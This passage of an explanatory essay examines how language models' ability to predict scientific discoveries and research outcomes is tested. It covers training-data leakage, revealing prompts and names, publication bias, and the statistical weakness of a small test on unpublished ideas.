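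Talkie can also give details of the Second World War and the United Nations, which came after its cutoff, because later documents got past the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks by asking historical models about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage. But a modern language model helped choose the events, so the test favours well-known ones, and a model could pass even if its training data included a later physics textbook.

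Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail Hassabis's test even with perfect data. Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity from them, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, because deduction itself starts from assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a model might derive the rest of the theory if given those assumptions.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that models are "structurally incapable" of finding the assumptions themselves. Zhang Jiaxin reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this genuine conceptual progress, though he noted the AI had combined ideas already in the literature.

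### Hints from someone who knows the answer

The person who writes the prompt for a discovery test already knows the discovery, and their choice of facts can give much of it away. Hla's prompts included the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein developed that idea from 1907 onwards, after the model's 1900 cutoff. It also supplies part of the step that Zahavy considers the hardest. Physicists at the time had many unexplained observations and didn't know which ones would lead to a new theory, so a fairer prompt would also include the puzzles that led nowhere.

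Names can give away the answer too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell which of two competing explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, reinterpreted the evidence. It used three historical cases and two invented ones. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48% with the names replaced. Guessing would score 50%. But the model still got relativity right every time after the names were replaced, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable even with its symbols renamed.

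A reading list can have the same effect. *Reconstruction* (2026) gives models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that a paper cites, but not the paper itself, and asks them to recover the paper's main idea. That paper's authors probably chose many of the references because they already had the idea, so the list is much more focused than what a researcher starts with. *Reconstruction* acknowledges that the model may also have read the paper in training.

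### What the records leave out

Most research outcomes are less certain than general relativity. For example, a higher benchmark score may reflect a larger computing budget or a lucky run instead of a better idea. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which includes a pilot study in astronomy, judges a proposed research question by what scientists later did. This avoids relying on a rater's opinion, but funding and fashion also influence what scientists do. Citation counts have a similar problem, because a paper can be cited often by others who refute it. A model trained on either measure may learn to predict which work becomes popular instead of which work is correct.

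*Before the Action* (2026) reconstructs what people knew before they reached a conclusion, and doesn't require the model to reach the same conclusion. The model can therefore get credit for reasonable hypotheses that nobody pursued, but this brings back the need for someone to judge them.

Abandoned projects are a bigger problem because they leave few records. Suppose 100 teams each try a new method, and 30 of the methods beat the old one. If 27 of the 30 successes but only 7 of the 70 failures are published, the new method wins in 27 of 34 published cases, or 79%. A model that always backs the new method would score 79% on the published cases but only 30% on the next 100 projects if the success rate stayed the same.

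The leaderboard study shows signs of this bias. On the pairs with the largest gaps in score, most of the trained models did noticeably better when the newer idea had won. One model's stated reason was often that an idea was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues reply that newer ideas are often stronger. That is true of leaderboards, but partly because researchers have little reason to publish a method that does worse than existing ones.

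Wen, Si and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the losing one, so it didn't rely on any of these shortcuts alone, though some may have influenced it. The experiment records of Wang, Liu and colleagues are less exposed to publication bias because they include changes that made results worse.

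### Ideas nobody had published

The most direct test of whether this kind of judgement extends to unpublished research ideas used 35 ideas for prompting language models. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one, but nobody had released the ideas or results online. Wen, Si and colleagues compared each idea with an existing method and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. Their system correctly predicted which of the two had performed better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%.

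Someone flipping a coin would score 63.6% or higher about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result is consistent both with no skill and with the 77% the system scored on published ideas. Chance is also a weak baseline, because many new ideas fail and always choosing the existing method might do better. If the system's true accuracy is 63.6%, a test would need about 100 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing. At 103 hours per idea, that would take more than 10,000 hours of expert work.

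Helping a laboratory choose experiments may matter more to it than accuracy on pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues had their model pick three experiments from groups of 16. Giving it past records from the same set-up reduced the gain lost by missing the best candidate by an average of 58%. When the model chose 24 experiments over several rounds, starting with records from the same set-up raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and starting with records from other set-ups raised it by 11.6%.

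Computer experiments also make it easier to check a model on new ideas, since those in this study took an average of 65 chip-hours each. But if a laboratory runs only the experiments its model recommends, it won't learn how the rejected ones would have done, and its records will have the same kind of gap as the published literature. It can avoid this by also running a random sample of the ideas the model rejected.
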